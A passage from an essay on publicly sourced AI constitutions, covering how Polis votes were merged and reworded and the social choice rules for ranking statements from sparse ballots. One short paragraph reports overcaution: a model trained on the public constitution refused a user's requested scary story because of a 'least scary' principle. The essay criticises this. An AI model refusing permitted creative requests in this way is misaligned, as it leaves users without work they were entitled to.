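Merging statements creates a different gap in the data. Participants separately approved statements that the AI should encourage the common good, inspire "robust peaceful dialogue" and help communities flourish, and the final constitution combines all three in one principle. Nobody voted on the combination, and few people are likely to have voted on all three statements. If 90% of participants agree with each statement, the share who agree with all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

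Anthropic says it merged duplicate statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it, perhaps without seeing one another's versions. It acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better and is not sure it struck the right balance. Both concerns seem fair. Repeated submissions may show that people care about an idea, but their number also depends on which statements Polis happened to show to whom.

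Rewording can change a principle as well. Participants voted on statements about what the AI should or should not do, and the team turned these into instructions for choosing between two responses. One of the 75 instructions is to choose the response that is "least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on the public constitution for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who agree that a chatbot shouldn't be scary may well not want it to refuse a horror story that a user has asked for. This is a single prompt, which the researchers chose because they expected the models to differ, but more votes on the original statement would not have settled what people meant by it.

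Vague wording may also explain some of the consensus. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as one minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. The median was 0.25, as when 85% agree and 10% disagree. They take this as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But the constitution includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" or the one that is "most acceptable", which people can endorse while disagreeing about what is good or acceptable. If many statements are this agreeable, their scores will be close together, and ranking them will take more votes.

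### Why the trained model does not test the selection

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own, with everything else the same. The two performed about equally on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The Collective Intelligence Project's launch announcement, *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, calls this a success.

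The comparison shows that training on a publicly sourced constitution need not make a model worse on these tests, but not whether the votes picked the right statements, because the two documents differ throughout in both source and content. Testing the aggregation would require building several constitutions from the same votes, for instance by choosing statements by consensus score, by plain approval and at random from the 275, and training a model on each. Even then the benchmarks might not detect a difference, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its principles.

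### What later projects changed

The Collective Intelligence Project later built a version of the process that any group can use. Its *Community Models* describes a web tool in which members propose principles and vote on them through Polis. The tool keeps only principles that score well on group-aware consensus. It then applies the resulting constitution without retraining a model. For each question, the AI drafts an answer, checks it against the principles and revises it.

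The Collective Intelligence Project had several groups write constitutions for chatbots, including Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy, Nigerian social-media influencers and people returning from long prison terms. The former prisoners' principles included advice to contact a lawyer before a parole officer, which the organisation thinks outside experts would probably have missed. All of these three groups completed a constitution, but members made little use of their chatbots. The organisation concludes that collective rules are more useful where one system serves a whole institution, such as a school district or a hospital, than for personal assistants that each user can instruct separately. It also found that people agree easily on abstract values such as fairness but have more trouble saying what an AI should do differently.

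A small community can come much closer to a full vote matrix, since its members may be able to judge every proposal. Its scores will still be unstable if its opinion groups are small. Suppose a community has two groups of ten, and nine people in each agree with a principle. With Polis's usual adjustment for small numbers, the score is 0.69. If one of the two dissenters changes their mind, it rises to 0.76, which would have passed the 2023 cut-off. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists the published models, including one based on the original 2023 exercise, but it shows no vote counts, so a visitor cannot tell how firm the support for a principle was.

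In Taiwan, the civic-technology community vTaiwan used Polis votes to choose topics for discussion. At its December 2024 workshop on AI regulation, participants deliberated on the five statements that had most divided people online. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53.1% of participants changed their stance on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30.0% on whether the market should settle AI's effects on industry. These statements concerned public policy and were chosen for being divisive, so opinions on whether a chatbot should be honest may be steadier. The changes still point to a source of error that a standard error omits, because it treats each person's vote as fixed. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that deliberation might have produced a more considered result than separate votes did.

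*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording disagreement in a national AI constitution itself by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would carry a minority version with the same standing as the main text if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to an identifiable part of the public and concerns values rather than facts. This would have given the 2023 organisers an alternative to dropping every statement that one group opposed. But the scheme has been tested only in a simulation, which modelled bad-faith participants rather than missing votes, and none of the three labels fits a statement with too few votes. Even "underdetermined" is reserved for questions that a constitution deliberately leaves open.

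*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the sparse matrix, by not asking people to vote on one another's statements. It starts from people's written descriptions of the values that AI should follow. A language model splits these texts into single principles, and a clustering method groups those with similar meanings, with a safeguard meant to keep smaller value groups represented. The language model then summarises the most typical principles in each group, and the system ranks the summaries by how central they are among all the texts, which the paper calls a "soft proxy for consensus". Survey participants preferred a constitution made partly in this way to one inferred only from people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. The survey did not compare it with a constitution based on votes. Centrality shows that many people wrote something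 similar, but not whether people who wrote about other things would agree. The 139 votes per statement in 2023 could at least estimate that agreement.

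## Axioms and rules for ranking statements from partial ballots

The same sparse set of votes can produce several defensible rankings, depending on the rule that turns votes into scores. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, compares rules by their axioms, which are conditions that a rule should meet however people vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that such axioms give principled criteria for evaluating collective control of AI. But the classic axioms assume that every voter judges every statement, and several of them have competing versions for cases where voters judge different statements.

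### One statement with ten votes and another with three hundred

Suppose that 9 of the 10 people who answered statement X agree with it, that 250 of the 300 who answered statement Y agree with it, and that nobody passed. Four simple rules do not all rank the same statement first. A is the number of agreements and N is the number of answers.

| Rule | X | Y | First |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of agreements, A | 9 | 250 | Y |
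| Approval rate, A/N | 0.900 | 0.833 | X |
| Smoothed rate, (A + 1)/(N + 2) | 0.833 | 0.831 | X, barely |
| Lower end of the 95% Wilson interval | 0.60 | 0.79 | Y |

The smoothed rate, which Polis uses within each opinion group, pulls 9 out of 10 a long way towards one half and hardly moves 250 out of 300. The Wilson interval is a standard range for the true approval rate that works reasonably well in small samples. With p = A/N and z = 1.96, its lower end is:

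- [p + z²/2N − z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)
- for X: (0.900 + 0.192 − 0.267) / 1.384 = 0.60
- for Y: (0.833 + 0.006 − 0.043) / 1.013 = 0.79

An organiser who would be embarrassed to publish an unpopular principle has good reason to rank by the lower end. But that rule would rank a good statement low if it arrived late, so an organiser looking for overlooked ideas would do better to collect more votes on X before ranking anything.

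### How the axioms change

Anonymity means that the result does not depend on who cast which ballot. It extends easily to partial ballots, as long as unanswered statements stay unanswered when people swap ballots. All four rules satisfy anonymity, but it doesn't guarantee that the ten people who answered statement X resemble the three hundred who answered statement Y.

Neutrality means that the rule treats all statements alike, so renaming them just renames the result. All four rules satisfy it. On a platform that chooses what people see, most of us would want a stronger condition, exposure neutrality, which means that a statement should not move up or down merely because more people saw it. Only the approval rate satisfies this condition. If 100 people had answered X and 90 of them had agreed, its approval rate would still be 0.90, but its count of agreements would rise from 9 to 90, its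 smoothed rate from 0.83 to 0.89, and its Wilson lower end from 0.60 to 0.83, which would put it ahead of Y.

Monotonicity means that extra support never hurts a statement. On partial ballots, a statement gains support when someone changes a disagreement to an agreement or fills an empty cell with an agreement. Neither change lowers its score under any of the four rules. A new disagreement doesn't affect the number of agreements, but it lowers each of the other three scores unless that score is already zero. Counting agreements therefore ranks a statement with 9 agreements from 10 answers level with one that has 9 from 900.

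Unanimity is harder to restate for partial ballots. Under one version, X should rank above Y if everyone who answered X agreed with it and someone who answered Y did not agree with Y. The approval rate satisfies this version, so it ranks a statement with a single vote, in agreement, above a statement that 299 of 300 people support. The other three rules violate it, which seems the better choice.

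Under a second version, statement X should rank above statement Y if everyone who judged both favours X. No rule that scores each statement from its own totals can satisfy this version, as two small matrices show.

| | X, first matrix | Y, first matrix | X, second matrix | Y, second matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | agree | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Person 2 | disagree | – | agree | – |
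| Person 3 | – | agree | – | disagree |

Only person 1 judged both X and Y, and favours X in the first matrix and Y in the second. But each statement has one agreement and one disagreement in both matrices, so a rule that uses only totals must rank X and Y the same way in both.

Independence, in its usual form, requires the order of X and Y to depend only on how people voted on X and Y. All four rules satisfy this, as well as the stricter condition that a statement's score depends only on its own votes. The stricter condition is incompatible with the second version of unanimity.

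### Adding up two groups of voters

Another axiom, reinforcement, requires that a statement that wins in each of two separate groups of voters also wins when the groups vote together. Ranking by approval rate can violate this axiom when the groups answered different statements at different rates. Suppose the platform shows Y widely in the first week and X widely in the second, when voters are more critical. X can then have the higher approval rate in each week but the lower rate overall, because most of its votes come from the more critical group.

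| | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First week | 90 of 100 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Second week | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both weeks | 390 of 1,100 (35%) | 820 of 1,100 (75%) |

X leads by ten points each week but trails by almost forty overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Smoothed rates and Wilson lower bounds also reverse on these numbers.

Reinforcement matters because it nearly determines the form of the rule. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) proves that, for ballots listing a fixed number of favourites, the rules satisfying anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity are exactly the positional scoring rules. Continuity means that a large enough group of voters can always outweigh a smaller one. A positional scoring rule gives each option points for its place on each ballot and adds them up. *Voting with Partial Orders*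 (2024) proves the same for partial-order ballots, where a voter may leave any pair of options uncompared.

For agree and disagree votes, a simple rule of this kind gives 1 − t points for an agreement, −t for a disagreement and nothing for an empty cell, where the organisers choose t. The total is A − tN, or N × (approval rate − t). With t = 0.80, X gets 1 point and Y gets 10. With t = 0.85, X gets 0.5 and Y gets −5. Y leads when t is below 241/290, or about 0.831, and X leads when t is above it. At a given approval rate, the total is proportional to N, so showing a statement to more people moves its score further from zero. The additive rule therefore satisfies reinforcement but not exposure neutrality, and the reverse is true of the approval rate.

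| Rule | Exposure-neutral | A new disagreement can count against a statement | Reinforcement | Unanimous respondents always win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of agreements | no | no | yes | no |
| A − tN, with t between 0 and 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Approval rate | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Smoothed rate | no | yes | no | no |
| Wilson lower end | no | yes | no | no |

The conflict disappears if the organisers only want to know which statements meet a fixed approval threshold. If a statement has at least 80% approval in each week, it has at least 80% overall, because the combined rate lies between the two weekly rates. Simpson's paradox can reverse a comparison between two statements without taking either below a threshold it meets in every group.

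Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) give an axiomatic case for such bars in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* They prove that, among rules for deciding which options a society should consent to, only threshold rules meet four conditions. Threshold rules accept every option that at least a fixed share of voters approves. The conditions are that the decision on an option doesn't depend on the other options, that two options get the same decision if each voter values them equally, that voters' identities don't matter, and that an additional approval never hurts an option. Their model assumes that every voter has a utility and an approval verdict for every option, so it doesn't cover missing answers.

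Missing answers help explain why the axioms leave the order of X and Y open. With complete ballots, the number of approvals fixes the number of disapprovals, so an anonymous rule that judges each statement separately can only choose a cut-off. When answers are missing, the two numbers can vary separately, and the rule needs a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable combinations of them. A minimum approval rate gives one boundary, and a minimum lower end of the Wilson interval gives another. Both satisfy natural versions of the four conditions, but the Wilson boundary requires a higher approval rate for statements with fewer votes.

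A rule can also break reinforcement without being faulty. Suppose a statement passes if the lower end of its Wilson interval is at least 0.65. If 9 of 10 voters agree with it in each of two groups, the lower end is 0.60 in each, so it fails in both. When the groups are combined, 18 of 20 agree and the lower end rises to 0.70, so it passes. This is sensible for a rule that treats votes as evidence about a larger public, though it would be odd for one that only counts the wishes of those present.

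### Majorities among people who judged both

When people compare statements directly, the obvious extension of majority voting is to decide each pair by the votes of those who judged both, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three groups of twenty people. Everyone in the first group compares only P with Q and prefers P, everyone in the second compares only Q with R and prefers Q, and everyone in the third compares only R with P and prefers R. Then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by 20 votes to none.

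Voters disagreed in the earlier cycle with three complete ballots, where each majority was two to one, but here every comparison is unanimous. If the first two groups would rank the statements P, Q, R and the third R, P, Q, then complete ballots would put P above Q by 60 to 0, and both Q and P above R by 40 to 20. The cycle would then result from which statements each group compared. The cycle also shows that no ranking can always satisfy the second version of unanimity, since here it would have to put P above Q, Q above R and R above P.

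Pairwise results raise the same problem as X and Y. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The incomplete case* (2009) describes each pair by its turnout, the share of voters who compared the two options, and its margin, the share who preferred the first minus the share who preferred the second. With complete ballots, turnout is always 1. If, among 1,000 participants, one pair splits 3 to 0 and another 60 to 40, the first has a margin of 0.003 and the second 0.02, but the first result is unanimous. Whether it counts as the stronger or the weaker majority depends on how much weight the rule gives to a comparison made by only three people.

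For many pairs of statements, no voter will have compared the two. *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two* gives an example with nine judges and four options. Three judges find option 1 better than option 2, three find 1 and 3 equally good, and three find 2 and 4 equally good. Nobody has compared 3 with 4, but 3 is plausibly better than 4 because it tied with 1, while 4 tied with 2, which was judged worse than 1. Sports tables have the same difficulty when teams play different schedules.

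To reach this conclusion, a rule must use votes on options 1 and 2 to order options 3 and 4, which independence forbids. Independence guards against irrelevant influences when ballots are complete, but when pairwise data is very sparse, it prevents a rule from using most of the available information. Models such as Bradley–Terry violate independence by design, because they infer a strength for each statement from all the comparisons together.

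### Borda scores for statements left off the ballot

The Borda count scores each statement by its position, so it needs a rule for statements a voter leaves unranked. *The Borda class* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2021) compares three such rules for ballots on which voters list only their favourites, in order. If a voter lists k of m options, the listed ones score m − 1, m − 2 and so on, down to m − k. Each unlisted option scores 0 under the pessimistic rule, m − k − 1 under the optimistic rule, and (m − k − 1)/2 under the averaged rule, which is the mean of the scores it could have received if the voter had ranked everything.

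All three assume that the voter likes the unlisted options less than the listed ones. That assumption fails when the platform chooses which statements the voter sees. Jonas, from the five-person example at the start, ranked B above C above E because he was shown only those three statements, but his favourite was A.

| Version | B | C | E | A and D (not shown) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
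| Optimistic | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Averaged | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Wins only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wins minus losses | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The first three versions score A below E, the statement Jonas likes least. The fourth, which Terzopoulou and Endriss earlier introduced as "shortsighted Borda", counts only the statements that a voter explicitly ranked lower. It no longer scores A below E, but it treats an unseen statement like one that lost every comparison. The last version subtracts losses from wins, so an unseen statement gets a neutral zero. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that it gives the same result as averaged Borda on lists of favourites, where unlisted options do count as losers. It seems the best of the five for subsets that a platform chose. A statement that usually wins still gains more points the more often it appears. Dividing by the number of comparisons would remove that advantage,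 but the rule would then violate reinforcement.

The choice can decide the winner even when ballots are genuine lists of favourites. In one of Terzopoulou and Endriss's examples, four voters list only option a, and five voters rank all four options and put a last. The other three options share the remaining points evenly.

| Version | a | Each of the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | 12 | 10 |
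| Averaged | 12 | 14 |
| Optimistic | 12 | 18 |

Pessimistic Borda elects a, although a loses to every other option by five votes to four. Ordinary Borda can never elect such an option, called a Condorcet loser. The pessimistic version also gives voters an incentive to list only one favourite, since every option they leave out gets no points.

Terzopoulou and Endriss characterise a larger class containing all three versions by the four axioms behind scoring rules, plus monotonicity and top-cancellation, which says that if every voter lists the same favourites above everything else, and each pair of these favourites ties, the rule must treat the favourites alike. The pessimistic version follows from also requiring that an unlisted option's result not depend on how many others are tied with it at the bottom. The averaged version follows from instead requiring that all options tie whenever every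 pair of them ties. This last requirement is hard to object to, and it would rule out the convention that elected a.

### Should a long ballot count for more?

A participant who ranks 20 statements expresses 190 pairwise preferences, while one who ranks three expresses only three. In *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, Terzopoulou and Endriss study rules that weight each preference based only on the size of its ballot. One natural choice is constant weights, which count every preference once and so give the longer ballot about 63 times as much total influence. Another is "equal-and-even" weights, which divide one vote equally among a ballot's preferences, so each counts 1/190 on the longer ballot and 1/3 on the shorter one.

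The first of the two axioms is a very cautious form of majority rule. If nobody compared two options with anything except each other, the one that more people prefer must rank higher. Suppose 51 people prefer P to Q and also rank nine unrelated pairs, while 49 people prefer Q to P and compare nothing else. Equal-and-even weights give P 51 × 1/10 = 5.1 and Q 49, so the minority wins. The proof generalizes this example. If weights differ between any two ballot sizes, then in a large enough group, a narrow majority whose comparisons get less weight loses. The axiom therefore requires the same weight for every ballot size.

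Under the second axiom, splitting, people whose ballots cover different pairs and do not contradict one another should be able to combine their ballots and all submit the combined ballot without changing the result. Suppose one person prefers P to Q and another prefers R to S. If both submit both preferences, constant weights count each preference twice, which doubles the two people's influence. Equal-and-even weights count each preference as 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the same as before. This is the only weighting that satisfies the axiom when the original ballots are the same size, and no weighting satisfies it when the sizes differ. For example, if a ballot with one pair merges with a ballot with two, equal-and-even weights give each of the three preferences a total weight of 2/3, whereas before the merger the single preference had a weight of 1 and the other two had 1/2 each.

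No weighting by ballot size therefore satisfies both axioms. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove this for rules that return a full ranking, a single winner or a fixed number of winners, so an organiser who wants only a top ten must also choose between the axioms.

Their theory applies to people who truly have no preference about the missing pairs. On a voting platform, the size of a ballot mostly reflects how long someone stayed, which is a poor reason to give them more or less influence. In Gelauff's Polis data, where the median participant cast 28 votes, constant weights would give each of the most active tenth at least roughly five times the median participant's influence. But under equal-and-even weights, if an author leaves without voting, the agreement that Polis records automatically would count 28 times as much as any one vote by the median participant. This is another reason to remove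 the automatic votes first.

### Kemeny distances with gaps

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences on the ballots. The easiest way to extend it to partial ballots is to count only the pairs each voter compared, as constant weights do when the output is a ranking. Another approach also scores unresolved pairs. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2025) adds 1 to the distance between two votes for each pair they order in opposite ways and 1/2 for each pair tied in exactly one of them.

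Treating every pair that a ballot leaves open as a tie in this sense does not change which collective ranking is best. A ranking without ties incurs a penalty of 1/2 for each open pair whichever way it orders the two statements, so these penalties add the same amount to every such ranking. However, dividing each ballot's distance by the number of pairs it settles can change the best ranking. This makes short and long ballots comparable, but it amounts to using equal-and-even weights and so gives up the cautious majority axiom.

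Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences, can always handle a cycle, but the result doesn't always reflect opinion. Suppose twenty people prefer P to Q, another twenty prefer Q to R, and another twenty prefer R to P. Three rankings tie, each contradicting 20 preferences. If only ten people had compared R with P, the ranking P, Q, R would contradict ten preferences and win outright. The platform would have decided the order by showing that pair less often, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

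Comparisons that voters imply but don't state can also change the result. Terzopoulou and Endriss mention a profile in which one voter ranks P, Q, R in full, while two others each state only that they prefer P to Q and R to P, which implies that they prefer R to Q. If the rule counts only stated preferences, P-Q-R and R-P-Q each contradict two and tie. If it also counts the implied preferences, P-Q-R contradicts four and R-P-Q still contradicts two. Such implications are worth filling in before counting if one is willing to assume that voters are consistent.

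Computation is a practical obstacle for large pools. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that deciding whether one option ranks above another in a best ranking is at least as hard with partial ballots as under ordinary Kemeny, which has no known method that is fast in every case. Organisers who need only the top of the list can avoid this problem, because finding a single winner or a fixed-size set by the same kind of pairwise counting is easy. With complete ballots, these versions reduce to Borda.

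### Which statements could still win

Another approach is to consider every way of filling the gaps in the ballots instead of choosing one convention for them. A possible winner is an option that wins under at least one completion of the ballots, which Terzopoulou and Endriss trace to Konczak and Lang (2005). A necessary winner wins under every completion. *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) uses the corresponding notions of weak and strong Condorcet winners. It shows that giving a voter a weight of three affects these winners in the same way as adding two identical voters, so the approach also works after reweighting.

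A necessary winner is about as safe as a result can be, because it requires no assumption about why votes are missing. A sparse matrix will rarely have one, however. Suppose that 1,000 people took part in the vote on X and Y, and that the statement with the most agreements once everyone has answered wins. X already has 9 agreements and 1 disagreement, so it could end with 9 to 999 agreements. Y could end with 250 to 950, so either can win and neither is a necessary winner.

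A statement can be ruled out as a winner only if a rival already has more agreements than the statement could ever receive. The most it could receive is the number of participants minus its disagreements, so its disagreements and the rival's agreements must add up to more than the number of participants. That can't happen while fewer than half of the participants have answered each statement. In the 2023 exercise, 1,002 people cast an average of at most 139 votes per statement. Even if all 139 voters on one statement had disagreed with it and all 139 on another had agreed with it, the sum would be 278, and the first statement could still win.

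The method is this weak because it treats every completion equally, including those in which everyone who never voted on "AI should be an ordained minister" agrees with it. Xia and Conitzer (2008) showed that identifying possible winners under Borda is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast for every set of ballots. This hardly matters here, because when nearly all the votes are missing, every statement is usually a possible winner. Possible and necessary winners are more useful in small or nearly complete votes, where they can show that the remaining answers no longer matter. In a sparse vote, any narrower conclusion needs an assumption about which completions are likely.

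### Recovering opinions that everyone shares

Another test of a rule is whether it recovers participants' shared opinions when each person reports only some of them. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) call this property sparse unanimity in *Robust Sparse Voting*. They study participants who give numerical scores on private scales, so one person's scores may be generally higher or more spread out than another's even when both mean the same thing.

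In one example, four options have shared scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score the first three options as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Both sets of scores are shifted or stretched versions of the shared scores. A common way to make them comparable is to rescale each voter's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
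| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half, rescaled | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | – |
| Second half, rescaled | – | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Second half moved up by 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

The averages have gaps in the ratio 1 : 4 : 1, while the true gaps are 1 : 2 : 1. The rescaling gave the worst option each person saw the same score, although these options weren't equally bad. Both halves scored options 2 and 3, and adding 1/3 to all of the second half's scores makes the two halves agree on these options. The combined scores are then 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3, which have the correct gaps. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method that rescales each voter's scores independently can satisfy sparse unanimity. Their algorithm, Mehestan, finds a common scale using the options that more than one voter scored.

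The guarantee has two conditions besides the shared opinions. Every two voters must be comparable, which means that there are at least two options that both of them scored and to which each gave different scores. And enough voters must have scored every option. The required number depends on a second property of Mehestan, a limit L on how far any one voter can move any option's final score, which protects thinly scored options from manipulation. The number that Allouah and colleagues prove sufficient is:

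- (8 / L) × (largest gap between shared scores / smallest non-zero gap)²

In the example the gaps are 4 and 1, so with L = 0.1 the worst-case bound is 80 × 16 = 1,280 voters per option. Mehestan needed far fewer in simulations with 150 voters and 300 options. In those simulations, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when all voters were honest. At the lowest densities, however, rescaling each voter separately and taking medians did better than Mehestan, because few voters had enough options in common.

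Comparability would be a demanding condition on a real platform. If each person answers 28 statements drawn at random from 200, two people share about four on average, but roughly one pair in fifteen shares fewer than two. In a crowd of 1,000, the condition fails for more than 30,000 pairs. Simple agree/disagree votes also have little scale to recover, so the result is more relevant to projects that ask for ratings. Perfect agreement is also only a minimum test. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no algorithm that limits each voter's influence can also guarantee to recover preferences shared by only a majority.

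### What near-duplicates do

Open submission produces several wordings of the same idea, as it did with honesty in the 2023 exercise. When statements are ranked by approval rate, adding a second version of one does not change any other statement's score, but the new version can take up another place on the list, so a top ten with three versions of "be honest" contains at most eight ideas.

Duplicate statements also divide the votes. If 300 people would have answered one version, two versions may get 150 answers each. Ranking by number of agreements then gives each version about half the score, while its approval rate stays about the same but becomes noisier. With a fixed cut-off, the extra noise can help the idea, because each version is another chance to pass. If three versions get votes from different people and each has a one-in-three chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least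 one passes is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%.

Another problem with Borda is that adding a duplicate changes the scores of other statements. Suppose three people prefer P to Q and two prefer Q to P, so P wins by three points to two. Someone then submits Q′, a slightly clumsier version of Q that everyone ranks just below Q. Q now beats P by seven points to six.

| | P | Q | Q′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
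| Three voters: P, Q, Q′ | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two voters: Q, Q′, P | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Q now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about P and Q. Pairwise majority still puts P first, because P beats both Q and Q′ by three votes to two. The effect also occurs with partial ballots. If people compare random pairs, P wins 60% of its comparisons, while Q wins 40% of those against P and all of those against Q′, for an average of 70%. If people are indifferent between the two wordings and choose at random, Q wins only 45% and the effect disappears. The effect is also small in a large pool, where one duplicate makes up about one in 200 of a statement's opponents, but a dozen versions of the same idea make up several per cent.

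Organisers can merge duplicates before voting, but then moderators decide which differences in wording matter. A rule that chooses statements as a set can also reduce duplication, because a second version of a statement adds little for people who already approve the first. Justified representation is one way to judge the whole set, and it protects large groups that agree on a statement.

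## Proofs about choosing a representative set from partial approvals

Bachmann and colleagues treat the selection of a constitution as a multi-winner election in which the candidates are values and the winners together form the constitution. They point out that the process behind the 2023 public constitution had no formal guarantees and did not use established results on such elections. Their criticism covers the whole process, but the ranking step alone can leave a large minority unrepresented, just as a list of the most approved statements can.

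Suppose that 51 of 100 participants agree with statements A1 to A10 and reject B1 to B10, while the other 49 do the opposite, and that Polis sorts them into those two groups. Each A statement then has a consensus score of 52/53 × 1/51, or 0.0192, and each B statement has a score of 1/53 × 50/51, or 0.0185. All of these scores are very low, but if the organisers choose the ten highest-scoring statements, they still get A1 to A10.

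### What counts as representation

Let n be the number of participants and k the number of statements to choose. A set satisfies justified representation if every group of at least n/k participants who all approve the same statement includes someone who approves a statement in the set. In the example, n/k is 10. The 49 people all approve B1 but no A statements, so the set of ten A statements fails justified representation.

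Nine A statements and one B statement would pass, but one B statement seems too few for 49% of the participants. Extended justified representation accounts for group size. For every whole number ℓ up to k, if at least ℓ × n/k participants all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ of the chosen statements. The 51 people are enough for ℓ = 5 and the 49 for ℓ = 4, so the set needs at least five A statements and four B statements, and the tenth can be any statement.

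Both conditions depend only on the best-served member of a group. Halpern and colleagues therefore also use a condition on averages. If at least (λ + 1) × n/k participants have at least λ approved statements in common, they must approve at least λ of the chosen statements on average. For the 49 people, λ can be as high as 3.9.

Proportional approval voting satisfies all three conditions. A participant contributes 1 point for the first chosen statement they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the rule picks the set with the highest average:

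- score(W) = (1/n) × the sum over participants of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r), where r is the number of statements in W that the participant approves

| Chosen set | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 10 A, 0 B | 1.49 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 1.93 |
| 6 A, 4 B | 2.27 |
| 5 A, 5 B | 2.28 |
| 4 A, 6 B | 2.26 |

The set is balanced because each additional statement a person approves of adds fewer points. Replacing the sixth A statement with a fifth B statement takes 1/6 of a point from each of 51 people, 8.5 in total, and gives 1/5 of a point to each of 49 people, 9.8 in total.

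These conditions are easy to satisfy when some statements are popular with everyone. If all participants agree with the same ten statements, choosing those ten leaves nobody with a claim to more representation, and Halpern and colleagues note that nearly universal approval makes the extended condition trivial. That could easily happen with AI principles. A group that cares deeply about political neutrality would count as fully represented by ten bland statements about honesty and helpfulness, because the conditions depend on which statements people approve and not on how much those statements matter to them.

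### Why approval rates are not enough

Computing a set's proportional score requires knowing how many of its statements each person approves, which cannot be worked out from approval rates. Checking justified representation for ten chosen statements is just as demanding, because it requires the share of people who approve a given eleventh statement but none of the ten. Measuring that share takes eleven answers from the same person.

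When votes are sparse, few people answer every statement in a given set. Suppose 1,002 people each answer 34 statements drawn at random from 275, roughly the scale of the 2023 exercise. The expected number who answer both statements in a given pair is 1,002 × (34 × 33)/(275 × 274), or about 15. Requiring a third statement multiplies this by 32/273, and each further statement reduces it in the same way.

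| Number of given statements | People who answer all of them |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 124 |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.00000002 |

If each person gave 38 answers, which fits the 2023 vote total better, 19 people would answer both items in a pair and 2.5 would answer all three in a triple. Doubling the number of participants would double the count in every row of the table, so the last row would still be practically zero.

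One might hope to reconstruct the larger combinations from approval rates and pairs. Halpern and colleagues prove that this can fail.

### What questions fixed in advance can miss

In their model, each screen of questions is a query about at most t statements. To make their negative results as strong as possible, they begin with an "exact" query, which reveals what share of the whole population would give each combination of answers to those t statements. A method is non-adaptive if it fixes all its queries before anyone votes. Organisers may reasonably want such a method because early voters then can't influence what later voters see.

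Now suppose the organisers want two statements from a pool of m, and only three of the m have any approvals. Half the population approves only statement 1, and the other half approves both 2 and 3. Since n/k is half the population, justified representation requires statement 1. But all three statements have 50% approval, so a query that contains only one of them gives the same result whichever one it is. A query with two of them would help to identify statement 1, because half the population approves both 2 and 3, while nobody approves both 1 and 2.

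The organisers do not know in advance which three statements matter. Suppose each query covers one pair, and they query fewer than 1/18 of all pairs. The chance that they query any of the three useful pairs is at most 3 × 1/18 = 1/6. If they miss all three, they have to guess two of the three statements, and the guess includes statement 1 with probability 2/3. Their chance of success is therefore at most 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6.

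For 275 statements, 1/18 of all pairs is about 2,100 queries, and for 2,750 statements it is about 210,000, because the number of queries grows with the square of the pool size. Longer queries reduce the number but not the rate of growth. A larger set of lookalikes makes the guess much worse. If the second half of the population approves 39 statements instead of two, a blind choice of two from the 40 includes statement 1 only 5% of the time. Halpern and colleagues extend the argument to every k of at least 2.

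This result describes what happens as the pool grows while k and t stay constant, so it doesn't rule out success with a pool of 275 statements. A ballot with 34 answers covers 561 of the 37,675 pairs, so a thousand random ballots cover each pair about 15 times on average. Fifteen people are plenty to tell a pair that half the population approves from a pair that nobody approves. If the pool grew to 2,750 statements and people still answered 34, a thousand ballots would cover each pair only 0.15 times on average.

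For larger sets, even knowing exactly what share of the population approves each pair of statements may not be enough to choose a representative set. Halpern and colleagues give an example with k = 6 and seven statements, where 6/18 of the population approves each statement and 2/18 approves each pair. In one such population of 18 people, statements 2 to 7 form three couples: 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7.

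- Three people approve only statement 1.
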